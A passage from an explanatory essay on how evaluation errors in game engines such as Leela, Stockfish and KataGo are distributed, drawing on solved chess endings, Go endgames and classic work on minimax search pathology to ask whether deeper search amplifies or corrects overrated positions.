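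The squashed scale also affects what an evaluator learns. According to *TL;DR*, a forum post about training small chess networks, the usual method squashes the network's output and then penalises its squared distance from a target that mixes a squashed search score with the game's result. Under that penalty, confusing log-odds of 0 with 1 is penalised about 1,200 times as heavily as confusing 5 with 10, so training does little to correct the order of positions the network already scores as winning. If the network scores a lost position as a win, the penalty is close to 1 whether the log-odds are 5 or 50, whereas the logarithmic penalty that the post suggests as an alternative would keep growing with the log-odds.

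### Calibration at the top of the scale

If $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the log-odds of a real win at a score of exactly $s$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{won})}{P(\text{not won})}+\frac{d\,(2s-d)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the share of wins plotted against the score is a logistic curve, an S-shape that approaches 1. With exponential tails the curve levels off early, and with power-law tails it rises and then falls. A partial converse also holds. If the curve stayed logistic all the way up, the number of positions that aren't won would have to fall at least exponentially as the score rises, because otherwise the implied number of won positions would be infinite.

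*depth of satisficing* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, plots chess players' average results against an engine's evaluation and finds that a logistic curve fits almost perfectly. But a developer can make any rising curve logistic by stretching the evaluation scale, so the S-shape alone is weak evidence. Stretching the scale doesn't work if the curve levels off below 1 or turns down.

One published curve, in the Buffalo notes, levels off about 0.025 below a perfect score, so even with an overwhelming advantage players dropped about one point in forty. The curve is fitted to over 100,000 positions from games between strong amateurs, rated about 2000. The players are a likelier cause of the gap than the engine, since amateurs sometimes throw away won games, though exponential errors would produce a similar gap. The notes add that positions from the same game share a result, so the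 data contain less independent evidence than the number of positions suggests.

Stockfish's own calibration uses much stronger players. For the September 2026 update, the developers fitted a curve to 109 million positions from 2 million games between nearly equal versions of the engine. With a typical amount of material on the board, the fitted chance of winning rises from 50% at +1, which is how the scale is defined, to 99.3% at +2 and 99.996% at +3. If those numbers held under perfect play, they would be nearly conclusive evidence for light tails.

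There are good reasons not to rely on them that far up. The note that introduced the model, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), describes the match with the data as close especially for winning probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. In *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a forum exchange with kinderchocolate, the user Alayan explains that the project's test system stopped any game whose score stayed at four pawns for a few half-moves and recorded a win, although some of these games would have ended in a draw. If the evaluator overrates a drawn position badly enough, this rule records a win, so the result agrees with the mistaken evaluation.

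### What the available measurements look like

None of the three leading projects, KataGo, Leela and Stockfish, appears to have published how its evaluator's errors against true values are distributed, or what share of the positions its search scores highest are real wins. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) provides the closest substitute. It tested Leela on pairs of chess positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, using 400 MCTS node evaluations for each position. If the two scores differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference.

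In one test, they compared Leela's score before and after it played its recommended move in 400,000 positions, mostly from master-level games. The table converts their rounded percentages into approximate counts and compares them with two extrapolations, an exponential that continues the decline between the first two rows and a power law with an exponent of 2.8.

| Gap between the two scores (scale −1 to +1) | Positions found | Exponential | Power law |
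|---|---|---|---|
| over 0.05 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| over 0.1 | 10,400 | 10,400 | 11,200 |
| over 0.25 | 800 | 25 | 860 |
| over 0.5 | 120 | 0.001 | 120 |
| over 0.75 | 40 | practically 0 | 40 |
| over 1.0 | under 40 | practically 0 | 18 |

The power law fits well for such a simple curve, while the exponential is off by a factor of about 100,000 at a gap of 0.5. By Kwa and colleagues' standard, these gaps are effectively heavy-tailed. In one of the worst cases, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move.

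However, these gaps are only a proxy for errors. If Leela overrates a lost position equally before and after the move, the gap is zero, so the test misses errors the two evaluations share. The scores also include a small search, and the raw network may well do worse. Most importantly for selection, the counts cover positions from human games at every score level, and they don't show whether the bad cases are concentrated among the highest scores.

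More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Evaluating eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search. In a related test that rotated and reflected boards without pawns, a genetic algorithm designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

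Noughts and crosses is small enough to compare every evaluation with the exact result. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on the game until it played perfectly with search, then checked its value network on every legal position. The distribution of errors had a second peak near the maximum, where the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. From the figures they give, about 4% of positions had an error above 1.7, out of a possible 2. On a bounded scale, outliers can pile up near the limit like this, which is neither a light nor a heavy tail in the usual sense.

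The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. A version that started its training games from random positions, and so saw all of them many times, made no errors that large, which suggests that the cause was a lack of experience with those positions. The 4% shouldn't be applied to chess, because many of the positions would never come up between sensible players and the networks were tiny compared with Leela's, but the same cause may apply there. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, find that the frequencies of positions in AlphaZero's games follow a power law, with a few very common positions and a great many rare ones, and that AlphaZero learns them roughly from most to least common. A bigger network would learn more of the rare positions, but not all of them.

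Evaluation errors depend on a position's difficulty as well as its rarity. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests Leela's network without search on tactical puzzles. The network gave an average winning probability of 63.0% on the 23,601 puzzles it solved and 21.6% on a group it failed to solve. Its choice of move and its evaluation tended to go wrong on the same positions, whereas Grupen and colleagues often saw AlphaZero pick the winning move while its value network predicted a loss. The Leela figures are averages over positions that are hard by design, and they don't show how large the worst errors are.

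KataGo's documentation describes something similar in Go. KataGo's network predicts the squared difference between its own evaluation and the search's evaluations over roughly the next six turns. The predicted error is low in calm positions, jumps when a fight breaks out and drops when it ends. During a search, KataGo gives less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error. Training must have produced an enormous number of these differences, but the documentation doesn't report their distribution. They would also measure disagreement with KataGo's own search, which can be wrong too.

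This variation could explain the power law in Leela's gaps. If errors are normally distributed within each type of position but vary much more in sharp positions than in quiet ones, the combined errors can look heavy-tailed. An engine that can identify sharp positions can correct for this difference, as KataGo tries to, but it can't correct in the same way for an outlier in a position that looks quiet.

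### Tests that would tell the hypotheses apart

The most informative test follows from the odds formula. Take positions with known results, rank them by score, and count the real wins among the top tenth, the top hundredth and the top thousandth. With 10% wins overall and $d=1$ as before, the different kinds of error would give these shares:

| Positions kept | Normal | Exponential | Power law | Normal, but 1.5 times as wide for positions that aren't won |
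|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 33% | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| Top 1% | 56% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
| Top 0.1% | 74% | 23% | 11% | 2% |

In the last column, where the spread depends on the result, the share falls below the 10% that a random pick would give. With 20,000 solved positions, the top thousandth would contain 20, which is enough to distinguish 74% from 23% but not 23% from 11%.

Checking how often the evaluator ranks two positions correctly would be easier but could mislead. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) defines a "rate of heuristic flaw" from cases in which a lost position scores at least as high as a won one. With $d=1$, a randomly chosen won position scores below a randomly chosen lost one 24% of the time if errors are normal and 18% if they are exponential. The exponential evaluator is better by this measure, although it is far worse among the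 highest-scoring positions.

Statisticians would probably reach first for the Hill estimator, which measures how heavy a tail is from the largest observations. As *How to Make a Hill Plot* defines it, one sorts the data from largest to smallest, $X_{(1)}\geq X_{(2)}\geq\dots$, and computes

$$H_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}} .$$

If the tail falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, then $H_k$ approaches $1/\alpha$ as the sample grows, provided that $k$ also grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample. People usually plot $H_k$ against $k$ and look for a flat stretch. *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019) warns that a flat stretch is often missing or hard to find, and that some data sets have more than one.

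The Hill estimator is especially poorly suited to evaluation errors. Nuyts (2010), in *Inference about the tail of a Distribution. Improvement on the Hill Estimator*, reports that it does badly on data confined to a finite range, and proposes a correction. *A shift-optimised Hill-type estimator* reports that adding a constant to every value, as a consistently optimistic evaluator would, causes systematic errors in the estimate. For a power law with exponent 2, adding 1 to every error makes the exponent look like 2.6 if only the resulting values above 3 are used. The estimate also depends on the scale, so the same evaluator can appear heavy-tailed in log-odds and light-tailed in probabilities.

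A third test would vary the selection pressure directly. One could have an engine choose the highest-scoring of 10, 100 or 1,000 positions, or search for increasing lengths of time from the same starting point, and plot the true value of its choices. It would be a warning sign if the true value fell while the scores kept rising. Choosing among positions without further search is the cleaner experiment, because a longer search also gains information.

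All of these tests need positions with known results. The positions should be ones that a search visits, since those can differ greatly from positions in master games. In chess, tablebases give exact results once few pieces remain, and Haque et al. (2021) used them to test Leela.

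## What do comparisons with perfect play show?

Researchers can compare an engine with perfect play only in solved games or positions. Most of these comparisons test the engine's moves. Researchers give the engine a position with a known result and count a mistake if its move gives away a win or a draw.

A move test detects an evaluation error only if the error changes the engine's choice. Suppose one move wins and ten others draw, and a perfect evaluator scores a win at 1 and a draw at 0. If the actual evaluator scores the winning move at 0.3 and all the others at 0.1, the engine plays correctly despite an error of 0.7. If it scores one of the drawing moves at 0.35, the engine chooses that move and misses the win. Move tests therefore miss many errors, including large ones. But they do show how often the evaluator gives its highest score to a position that isn't won when a won position is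 available.

Mistakes by AlphaZero-style engines are harder to interpret because their networks have two outputs. The value is the evaluation of the position, and the policy is the probability the network gives each move before any search. Without search, these engines play the move with the highest policy, so their mistakes are weak evidence of errors in the value. The longer a search runs, the more the choice of move depends on the values.

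### Leela in solved chess endings

Chess tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces, including kings. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared Leela's moves with the tablebases for nine endings with three or four pieces. They tested every position where the choice of move affects the result, and they counted slow wins as correct.

In the three-piece endings, Leela's strong network made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search, and none with 400 simulations (passes of MCTS). The table gives its mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and one other piece. The figures for 800 and 1,600 simulations come from Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*

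| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

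Over all six endings, the policy alone was wrong in 0.23% of positions. A search of 400 simulations cut the number of mistakes by a factor of 67, and 1,600 simulations cut it by another factor of eight. Mistakes didn't increase with more search in any of these endings, whereas they would level off or increase if search mainly led Leela to overrated positions.

Training made a bigger difference than search. Haque and colleagues tested a weak network from early in Leela's training. Even with 1,600 simulations, it made about 80,000 mistakes in the six endings, while the strong network made about 48,000 without any search.

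Search helped less in a harder ending. Haque sampled 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. Leela's policy was wrong in 1.86% of them, a search of 400 simulations in 0.086%, and a search of 1,600 in 0.028%. Quadrupling the search therefore reduced the error rate only by a factor of about three. One ending, chosen partly for its difficulty, can't show how the error rate would grow in positions with twenty or thirty pieces.

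When the researchers sorted positions by distance to mate, Leela without search did worst at distances that few positions share. This fits Neumann and Gros's finding that AlphaZero learns common positions first, but the position counts came from a tablebase, and nobody had counted the positions Leela met in training. With 400 simulations the pattern disappeared. Search fixed nearly all mistakes in positions close to mate, however rare they were, and most of the remaining mistakes were in positions where mate was too far off for the search to reach.

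### When search overrules a correct move

Haque and colleagues also reported Leela's values for individual mistakes. In one position, White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and must move the king out of check from a rook. Kd3 and Kd5 win, but Kc3 only draws. On a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is 1, the network scored the position after Kc3 at 0.91, ahead of Kd3 at 0.85 and Kd5 at 0.39. It overrated the drawn position by almost as much as the scale allows. The policy also ranked Kc3 above the winning moves, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to one of them.

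Sometimes the policy was right and the search made the choice worse. In an ending with queen against queen, the policy ranked the winning move above a drawing move, by 7.3% to 7.0%, but the values ranked the drawing move higher, by 0.28 to 0.27. A search of 400 simulations chose the drawing move, and one of 800 chose the winning move. The evaluator gave the two moves almost the same value, so its error here was not an extreme outlier.

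In an ending with a pawn on each side, the policy again gave the highest probability to the winning move, a pawn advance. The network scored the positions after this move and after the best drawing move between 0.10 and 0.15, close to a draw. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the drawing move. After the winning move, both sides promote a pawn, and White then wins the new black queen with a series of checks. At around 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions late in this line, which the network scored above 0.99. The average score for the winning move jumped, and from 2,700 simulations Leela played it.

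The longest failure is in Haque's five-piece sample. Leela chose a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then moves that only draw until simulation 80,187, and finally a different winning move. Haque calls this a local case of search pathology, in which deeper search produces worse decisions.

Cases like this are rare, but they account for a noticeable share of the mistakes that remain after search. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy was right but searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. The 400-simulation search, by comparison, removed a net 47,000 mistakes. But these 19 make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. The five-piece sample contains another 27, out of roughly 230 remaining mistakes.

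Haque's explanation is that the values were wrong throughout the subtree below a move. As visits accumulate, the average value $Q$ outweighs the policy in Leela's choice, so the search follows the evaluator even where it is worse than the policy. A single outlier could hardly cause this, because it barely changes an average over a thousand evaluations. Unless two moves are almost tied, a search that stays wrong for thousands of simulations has probably collected many evaluations that err in the same direction.

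### What a large spread of losses can tell us

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested both engines' moves in 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with searches of up to 400 positions, which were tested only on four sets of positions where their error rates differed significantly.

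These averages combine very different error rates. In endings with four or five pieces, Stockfish's error rate ranged from 0.08% in drawn positions with queen and bishop against pawn to 9.6% in drawn positions with queen against rook. The mistakes also clustered within endings. When White had a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where the pawn was under attack, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. A mistake was therefore about five times as likely when the pawn was under attack. If the errors were independent noise, they wouldn't depend on a feature of the board.

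Some of the mistakes in the Stockfish figures may not come from its evaluator. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish then offered as a setting, although its full strength is much greater. If they used Stockfish's strength limiter, it would have made the engine play some weaker moves by design.

Sadmine and colleagues also estimated the cost of wrong moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, for four-piece positions in which only one engine went wrong. Leela's mistakes cost about 408 centipawns on average, with a standard deviation of 1,739. Stockfish's cost about 282, with a standard deviation of 1,476. (The paper gives the first average a minus sign and the second a plus sign, without explaining why.)

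A standard deviation four or five times the mean looks like a sign of heavy tails. In an exponential distribution, the two are equal. If the loss from a wrong move could never be negative, such a high ratio would at least mean that a few very large losses dominate the average.

But light-tailed distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. Engines have to give a forced mate some arbitrary large score. If 3.2% of Leela's mistakes lost 10,000 centipawns because they changed whether the engine found a mate, and the rest lost 93, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported ones, even though a distribution with only two values has no tail. A bell curve would match them too if about 41% of the losses were negative. This can happen when an engine measures the losses, because it may score its own wrong move higher than the right one.

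Measuring how quickly large errors become rare would require the individual losses, or at least the number above 500, 1,000 and 2,000 centipawns, rather than just a mean and a standard deviation. Even this data would cover only positions where an engine had already made a mistake, and it would measure the mistakes in centipawns, whereas the true loss under perfect play is always exactly half a point or a whole point.

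### KataGo and the half-point win

Go has no comparable tablebases because the game doesn't get simpler as it goes on. Exact solutions exist for small boards and for some endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. A solver can work out each area on its own and then combine the results.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but very few of White's moves win. They also used modified versions with clearer borders between the areas, and easier positions derived from these. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

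| Test positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of problem C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

They then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. A weaker network improved steadily on the original and modified problems, but its success rate reached only about 60%, roughly the strong network's rate without search. The strong network's success rate first rose and then declined. Of the results in these studies, this decline comes closest to showing true value falling as selection pressure grows.

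But it is weak evidence for a general decline. With 22 problems, one more right or wrong answer changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and these problems were designed to be hard. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo's correct choices in several of these endgames are largely due to chance. Two of the problems show what happens inside the search.

In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo's policy gives it 10%, less than each of three losing moves, J13, E5 and F11. As the search grows, it favors J13 less and F11 more, while its preference for K1 rises for a while and then falls. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits go to F11. According to Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, KataGo still hadn't found K1 after 200,000 visits. Its estimates of White's winning chances stayed around 30–34%, although the true figure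 is 100%.

*Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) describes a modified version of problem C.11, a more complicated position with four winning moves and 29 separate undecided areas. After 1,600 visits, the score of the winning move P9 rises sharply and KataGo starts choosing it. With a longer search, P9's score falls again and KataGo settles on C5, which loses. The losing moves keep high win rates throughout.

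One reading is that the longer search found and exploited an outlier. C5 and F11 lose, so any score above zero overrates them. A search that keeps evaluating positions after such a move may be exploring the lines the evaluator scores too high. C.11 fits this reading best, because KataGo had found a winning move and more search made it switch to another.

The other reading is that the evaluator can't distinguish a half-point win from a half-point loss, so the search is choosing between nearly equal scores. In C.3, KataGo's scores for all the moves are close together. It underrates K1, which wins, by at least 66 percentage points. It overrates F11, which loses, by only about half as much, and F11's score doesn't stand out from those of the other losing moves. If the evaluator gives every move roughly the same wrong score, small differences decide the choice, and more search can change the choice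 without improving it.

Husna and Müller have further evidence that KataGo hasn't learned these small differences. In many endgames, one kind of move gains more than any other, but a slightly weaker move may still win if White has a large enough margin. In 345 such positions from the simplified versions of C.11, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the win but found the most valuable move only 73.8% of the time. The policy alone found it 72.8% of the time, so the search barely helped. KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

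The second reading explains more of the results, including why KataGo switches between several losing moves in C.3. Both readings could be true, because an evaluator that can't distinguish between moves may also overestimate some lines, which a search would then favor. Examining the positions at the end of the lines that made C5 and F11 look best could separate the two. A few enormous overestimates there would support the first reading, while similar errors in the lines after every move would support the second. Husna and Müller propose a related test for future work, measuring KataGo's win-rate errors separately for winning and losing moves.

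These failures can occur without a middlegame blunder or an opponent who sets traps. With perfect play, White wins from all 120 of the perfect-game positions used in the matches. Playing as White, the exact solver won all 120 games, while KataGo won 109 and lost 11 against the solver.

### Measuring the values themselves

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured evaluation errors directly. They trained networks on Connect Four and on 7×7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. They used solvers to get the exact results of the test positions, then averaged the absolute difference between each network's scores and those results.

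They compared two ways of training an evaluator. Their version of AlphaZero learns to predict the final results of its own games. The alternative learns from the scores of the positions one move ahead. If $V$ is the network's current evaluation, $f(s,a)$ is the position after playing move $a$ in position $s$, and $r$ is the result if that move ends the game (otherwise zero), the training target is, apart from a discount factor,

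$$y(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)-V(f(s,a))\right].$$

The minus sign is there because $V$ is always the value for the player to move, and after the move that is the opponent.

Training with this method was stable in all 20 runs in both games, and the resulting evaluations were more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. AlphaZero's evaluations did improve with more search during training. The method could have suffered from the optimizer's curse, because every target is the best of several flawed scores. A network could therefore learn from its own most optimistic errors and then produce larger ones. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors may cancel because the players alternate.

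More accurate values also led to better decisions. Looking just one move ahead against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, the directly trained network averaged 0.38 in Hex, on a scale where 1 means winning every game, and lost narrowly in Connect Four with −0.09. When the researchers kept AlphaZero's search and policy but replaced its values with the directly learned ones, AlphaZero made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent at every search length tested.

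The test most relevant to outliers used minimax in Connect Four, with no policy to guide it. Minimax doesn't average scores, so overrated positions should hurt it most. Both evaluators nevertheless played better as the search got deeper, and the more accurate one stayed well ahead. So in this game, at these depths, the harm from choosing overrated positions was smaller than the benefit of looking further ahead.

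An average error doesn't show how common or how large the worst errors are. On a scale from −1 to +1, an average of 0.05 could mean that every position is off by 0.05, or that one in forty is off by the maximum of 2 and the rest are exact. Boige and colleagues also point out that an evaluator with the same error everywhere would look inaccurate but choose perfect moves. The test sets were small, with 1,500 positions from random play for the main Connect Four results and 445 for Hex, so they would probably miss rare errors.

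AlphaZero's values may have been less accurate because it learns from games that contain mistakes. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked the self-play games of their AlphaZero-style system against exact solvers. In Connect Four, the player to move was losing in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14%). Like the unfinished games in Braun's system, these games give the network wrong training targets, which the network's own blind spots help cause.

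Kong and colleagues mainly tested moves. In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves matched the solver's choice, and every game had at least one mismatch. This standard is strict, because the solver chooses the quickest win and a slower win counts as a mismatch. They also tested Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. In Chomp, any move that keeps a winning position winning counts as optimal, but the system still matched the solver only 47.4% of the time on a 10×11 board.

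Kong and colleagues then trained a version with extra guidance from the solver. On the 10×11 board it played all 60 games perfectly from the start, but it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. They suggest that it had become good at the positions that perfect play reaches and remained unreliable elsewhere. A search visits many positions that neither player would allow in a good game, so an engine that plays flawless games can still misjudge positions inside its search.

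The largest individual errors come from Go problems about whether a group of stones can avoid capture. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven such problems that their programs had solved exactly. In a position that Black wins, the value network gave White 0.99 on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), an error of 1.99. In another problem, the network gave Black 0.99 after White's winning first move, but search later lowered that score to −0.95.

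Both problems involve an unusual tactic in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures the opponent's stones in return. Shih and colleagues suspect that the tactic was too rare in training. The examples can't show how common these errors are, because the network was small and trained specifically for such problems, and the researchers chose the seven problems partly because they were interesting. They show that an evaluator can give a wrong evaluation with almost complete confidence, and that a search can correct it. The better of the two programs solved both problems, after examining about 47,000 and 23,000 positions.

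### How far the results carry over

Solved positions differ from most of the positions an engine evaluates. In a four-piece chess ending, a search can often reach checkmate or a decisive promotion within a few hundred simulations, so it replaces uncertain scores with nearly certain ones. In a middlegame, almost every line ends in another estimate, so the tablebase results may make search look safer than it is with thirty pieces on the board. The Go problems may make search look worse than it is, because each is decided by half a point, unlike a typical game.

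A network could also become more accurate in solved chess endings while becoming less accurate in the rest of the game. Neumann and Gros found that in some games, larger AlphaZero networks fail to improve on smaller ones. This tended to happen in games where late positions are among the most frequent. The larger networks concentrated on those positions and got worse at the early ones, which matter more. The engines in these studies are also no longer current. Haque and colleagues used a Leela network from 2021, and later networks may make fewer of the same errors.

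Othello lets researchers test an evaluator earlier in the game. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa used the evaluator of Edax, a strong Othello program, to predict the results of positions with 36 of the 64 squares still empty, sometimes adding a search two moves deep. A computer cluster then solved the positions that the proof needed. Some predictions were wrong, and Takizawa had to find and solve more positions to complete the proof.

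The raw data are public, so someone could compare the predictions with the solved results and count how often the evaluator was badly wrong at each score. The positions compared would be middlegame positions that a search had selected, which neither the chess tablebases nor the Go problems provide. The comparison would have gaps, because the proof often needed to show only that a result was above or below a limit close to a draw. It could still find positions that the evaluator scored as clear wins but that were actually draws or losses.

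## What happens to errors as they move up the search tree?

More search removed most of Leela's mistakes in solved chess endings, but in a few positions it made Leela or KataGo abandon a winning move. To explain both results, we need to trace an evaluation error up the search tree to the choice of move. The simplest case is a position with two moves.

### Two moves and a 10% error rate

Suppose every position is either won or lost and offers two moves, and the evaluator misjudges one position in ten at random. If the engine evaluates the current position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. It can instead look one half-move ahead, evaluate the positions after both moves, and consider the current position won if either looks won.

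*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) gives the error rates for looking ahead at two moves when each evaluation has a 10% chance of being wrong. If both moves lose, the engine errs if it judges either one to be a win, which has a probability of $1-0.9^2$, or 19%. If one move wins and the other loses, it errs only if it misses the win and judges the losing move correctly, which has a probability of $0.1\times0.9$, or 9%. If both moves win, it errs only if it misses both, which has a probability of $0.1^2$, or 1%.

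Looking ahead therefore nearly doubles the error rate in lost positions and lowers it in won ones, so its overall effect depends on how common each kind is. If wins and losses are randomly distributed, and the player to move has the same chance of being in a lost position at every level of the tree, the proportions of won and lost positions are as follows.

| The two moves | Share of positions | Error rate after looking ahead |
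|---|---|---|
| Both lose | 38% | 19% |
| One wins, one loses | 47% | 9% |
| Both win | 15% | 1% |

The average error rate is 11.7%, which is worse than not looking ahead at all.

Donald Beal published an analysis of this kind in 1980, hoping to show how much search helps. An edited version appears in Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*. Let $b$ be the number of moves in each position, $p$ the evaluator's error rate, which is small, and $k$ the share of positions that are lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, so $k=(1-k)^b$. In a lost position, any of the $b$ evaluations can mislead the engine, so the error rate is about $bp$. Exactly one move wins in a share $bk(1-k)^{b-1}=bk^2/(1-k)$ of positions, and there the error rate is about $p$. Everywhere else, at least two evaluations have to be wrong at once,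 which is rare enough to ignore. Looking one half-move ahead therefore changes the error rate from $p$ to $p'$, with

$$\frac{p'}{p}=bk+\frac{bk^2}{1-k}=\frac{bk}{1-k}.$$

This ratio is 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With forty, a search of four half-moves would make a very small error rate about 63 times as large, and Beal called the result "disappointing."

Dana Nau reached a similar conclusion in a 1979 doctoral thesis. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proves a more general theorem. It assumes that every position has at least some minimum chance of getting the evaluator's highest possible score, and that this chance depends only weakly on the scores of other positions at the same level. Under these assumptions, if there are enough moves per turn, a deeper search is increasingly likely to give every move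 the same score, so the engine ends up choosing at random.

Nau also tested search on games small enough to solve. In one, two players take turns cutting up a board of random 1s and −1s and throwing away all but one piece, and the last remaining square decides the winner. The evaluator counts the squares that favor a player. Nau used it to choose between a winning and a losing move, where random guessing would be right half the time. With five choices per turn and seven turns, the choice was right 59.4% of the time when searching one half-move ahead and 53.8% when searching five ahead. But with two choices per turn, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.1%.

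### Why chess programs mostly escape

Chess programs of the same period showed nothing like this. *Minimaxing* (Kaindl, 1988) describes a tournament between versions of the chess program Belle that searched to different depths. Each extra half-move of search added about 250 rating points. Either chess has some property that these models lack, or chess evaluators make a different kind of error.

Beal and Nau both concluded that nearby positions are more alike in real games than in the model. A chess move changes only a small part of the board, so if one move wins, others often win too. Beal added this to the model by giving the same result to every position in some sibling families, where siblings are positions reached by one move from the same position. With 16 moves per position, search reduced errors once more than about 30% of families shared a result.

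Under the same approximations, looking ahead multiplies the error rate by $b$ in a lost position. In a won position, an error normally matters only if there is a single winning move. If $s$ is the share of won positions that have only one winning move, two half-moves of search multiply the error rate by $bs$, so search helps when $s$ is below $1/b$. With forty moves per position, search helps only if fewer than one won position in forty has a single winning move. In Beal's original random tree, about one in five does. The Go endgames in which KataGo did badly were designed to have very few winning moves, so they are the kind of position where this model predicts that search can increase the error rate.

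Beal examined the chess ending with king and pawn against king to see how similar sibling positions are in a real game. If results were scattered at random, all moves would lead to the same result in about 5,000 of some 20,000 positions. The actual count was between 15,685 and 17,773, depending on the pawn's file, which is more than enough for search to help in the model. Nau built a version of the board-cutting game in which neighboring positions have similar strength. With five choices per turn, the success rate rose from 96.9% to 99.8% as search depth increased from one to five half-moves.

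Judea Pearl, who had invented the board-cutting game, doubted that real games have enough similarity. A bad enough move can ruin almost any strong chess position. Pearl showed that in games without this similarity, the evaluator's error rate would have to fall by more than half with each additional level to avoid pathology. His own explanation for why chess avoids pathology was that it is full of traps, moves that end the game early. A search scores these endings exactly, and a deeper search reaches more of them.

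Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this idea on the board-cutting game with two evaluators. One only counted squares, while the other also recognised some, but not all, positions that were already decided, such as a board with a complete row of 1s. In every setting where deeper search led to worse play with the first evaluator, play with the second did not decline. A search can therefore benefit without detecting every trap.

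Kaindl objects that actual game endings are too rare to explain the benefit in chess. Statistics from the program Merlin, collected at a world computer championship, suggest that such endings usually make up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, random endings cure a pathological tree only if their frequency passes a certain threshold. Kaindl thinks traps in a wider sense do matter, because search also finds forced wins of material. Engines with tablebases can recognise exact results well before checkmate, so the share of exactly known positions may now be higher in endgames.

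Kaindl also answers Pearl's doubts about similarity. A search tries mostly bad moves, so most of the positions it reaches strongly favor one side, and one more bad move rarely changes that. Pearl had argued, however, that minimax amplifies errors in real games and that the damage is only "masked by other processes." Rating gains can't settle whether he was right, because they measure only the net effect.

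### Scores with more than two values

Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, explained the benefit of deeper search without relying on similarity or traps. They kept the structure of Beal's model but let true values be any real number and gave the evaluator normally distributed errors. Deeper search improves the evaluation in this model.

Searching deeper reduces errors because each move changes a position's true value by a limited amount. If the current position is balanced, positions a few moves away are nearly balanced too, and a small error can make a slightly lost position look won. Further down the tree, many positions are clearly decided. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 gives a position the wrong sign 31% of the time if its true value is 0.5 from zero, but only 0.13% of the time if it is 3 from zero. Deeper searches therefore start from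 more reliable judgements about who is winning, which outweighs the amplification Beal found.

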